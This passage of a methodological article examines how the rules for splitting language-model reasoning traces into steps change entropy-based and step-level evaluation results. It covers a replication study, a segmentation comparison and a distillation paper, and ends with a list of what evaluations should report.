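| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 5 | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 5 | 51.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 8 | 1.3% |

The exclusions came mainly from a mismatch between the prompt and the splitting rule. The prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the program needed a blank line between steps. Mistral followed the instruction literally, so the program often counted its whole response as one step. Cochran reran 100 of Mistral's GSM8K problems and saved the responses. All 14 excluded responses had at least two steps when split at single newlines. Splitting at single newlines instead of blank lines raised the median number of pieces from 2 to 8 for Mistral and, on MATH-500, from 7 to 25 for Qwen.

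A response with few points also has fewer chances to fail the test. If entropy rose at random at 10% of transitions, 81% of responses with three points would pass, compared with 48% of those with eight. Mistral's high pass rate is therefore partly due to its formatting, and Cochran warns against comparing these rates between models.

The cap caused a different problem in long responses because it put the eighth piece and everything after it into one step. Depending on the run, about 41% to 56% of Qwen's MATH-500 responses had at least eight pieces. The longest had 55, so its last "step" would contain 48 pieces. The cap would also merge paragraphs 8 to 11 of the invented trace, putting the count, the addition, the check and the answer in one step.

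Despite these problems, the main finding held. Qwen's responses without a rise in entropy were more accurate than the others by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500, compared with 11.5 and 33.3 in the original study. The number of rises also predicted wrong answers for all four models on both benchmarks. The yes-or-no version of the test was nearly useless for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, because only 17 of its GSM8K responses and 3 of its MATH-500 responses passed.

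A result that depended on counting steps replicated much less well. Zhao found that the first two transitions recovered 76% of the accuracy difference, which would let a system stop early. In Cochran's runs, the figure was 50% for Qwen on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. It reached 85% for Mistral on GSM8K, but half of those responses had at most three points, so the first two transitions were often the whole response. The first two transitions cover very different amounts of reasoning under different rules for dividing a trace into steps.

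The correlation between correctness and the total fall in entropy from the first point to the last also varied across settings. For Qwen, it was −0.02 on GSM8K, close to the original result, and +0.41 on MATH-500, for which the original study did not report it. The merged tails might contribute to this difference, because they change what the last point measures.

Cochran's study differed from the original in several settings besides segmentation, including the sampling temperature, so it is not a controlled test of segmentation. Cochran also did not run the planned comparison of newline, sentence and fixed-length rules. The agreement on the main finding is still encouraging because the finding held despite all of these differences together.

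### One result under three rules

*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* comes closer to a controlled test, because it repeats the same analysis with different cuts. The study calculates the average token entropy of each step and derives two measures from it:

- The **local** measure counts sharp jumps between neighbouring steps. A jump is a change more than three standard deviations away from the trace's average change.
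- The **global** measure is the variance of step entropy across the whole trace.

For each problem, the researchers sampled five traces and selected one by its score. When they split the traces at blank lines, they concluded that traces with few jumps and high variance were more often correct. They then repeated the analysis with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens and with cuts at words such as "But" and "Wait".

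The table shows how often each pattern held across three models and three competitions, using the published accuracies. The blank-line results are averages over three runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Rule | Fewer jumps did better | Higher variance did better |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 2,048-token windows | 0 of 9, all tied | 8 of 9 |
| Signal words | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9, with 2 tied |

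The paper describes the main trends as stable across segmentation strategies. This description is fair for the local measure when signal words divide the trace, but the fixed windows don't test it. Among m numbers, none can be more than √(m − 1) standard deviations from their mean. A trace therefore needs at least 11 changes, or 12 steps, to contain a jump of more than three standard deviations. With 2,048-token windows, that means a trace longer than 22,528 tokens. Most traces were probably shorter and scored zero, which would explain why selecting for many jumps and selecting for few gave identical accuracy.

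The evidence for the global measure is weaker. The result held in most cases with fixed windows, but it reversed in three of nine cases with signal words and in three with the original blank-line rule. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points in a single run is one problem. These comparisons can't establish which rule is best, but they give reason to doubt that the global pattern is independent of how traces are divided into steps.

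### Four boundary rules in training

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation*, compared boundary rules for training. Their method finds a point where a small student model was very uncertain and extends it in both directions to the nearest boundary. A teacher model then rewrites the resulting segment, and the student learns to prefer the rewritten version. They tried four rules:

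- **Full stops** worked best overall.
- **Commas** generally did worse, especially on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they separate an operation from its justification.
- **Newlines** came close to full stops on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, but were weaker on HumanEval+.
- **Fixed lengths of 2,048 tokens** came close on MINERVA, a set of university-level mathematics and science problems, but did worse on the AIME 2026 competition.

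The ranking of the alternatives therefore depended on the benchmark. The experiment measured how accurate the student became after training, so it doesn't show which rule gives the fairest evaluation. Splitting at full stops may simply produce segments of a convenient length for a teacher to rewrite.

To evaluate the student's reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol divide it into steps by content rather than at full stops. They say that these steps need not match the training segments. One of their measures is the loop rate, the share of steps that repeat earlier reasoning without making progress. On AIME 2025, the loop rate was 15.6% for a Qwen3-4B student trained with their method and 24.0% for one trained with the standard method. Both figures depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol divided the text.

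### What an evaluation has to state

Two step-level scores are comparable only if they use the same steps, or if readers have enough information to work out how different steps would affect them. An evaluation should therefore state:

1. **The text and the cuts.** This includes whether the text is a raw trace, a summary or a finished solution, the prompt that produced it, and the exact splitting rule with any minimum length or cap. If a language model made the cuts, readers need its name and instructions.
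2. **The resulting steps.** For each model, readers need the typical number and length of steps, and the share of traces that the evaluator excluded, left whole, cut off or merged at a cap. Without the exclusion rates, Cochran's readers couldn't have known that Mistral's results covered only 86% of its GSM8K responses.
3. **What counts as wrong.** The rule has to cover steps built on an error, true but unjustified steps, and errors that the model later corrects, which OPV's verifier ignores.
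4. **How the judge answered.** Naming the first error and labelling every step can give different results. A process reward model also needs a stated threshold.
5. **How step scores became one score**, along with the score that guessing would achieve with that number of steps.
6. **Whether the conclusion survives another reasonable rule.** The second rule has to leave enough steps for the measure to work, unlike the 2,048-token windows in the test for jumps.

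Evaluators can also make their results reusable by recording each error's position in the original text as well as its step number. In the miscounted trace, the error would be the characters "32" in paragraph 8. Anyone could then divide the trace differently and find which new step contains the error, without paying annotators to reread it. Labels for the other steps don't transfer as easily, because a larger step may combine sound reasoning with a mistake.
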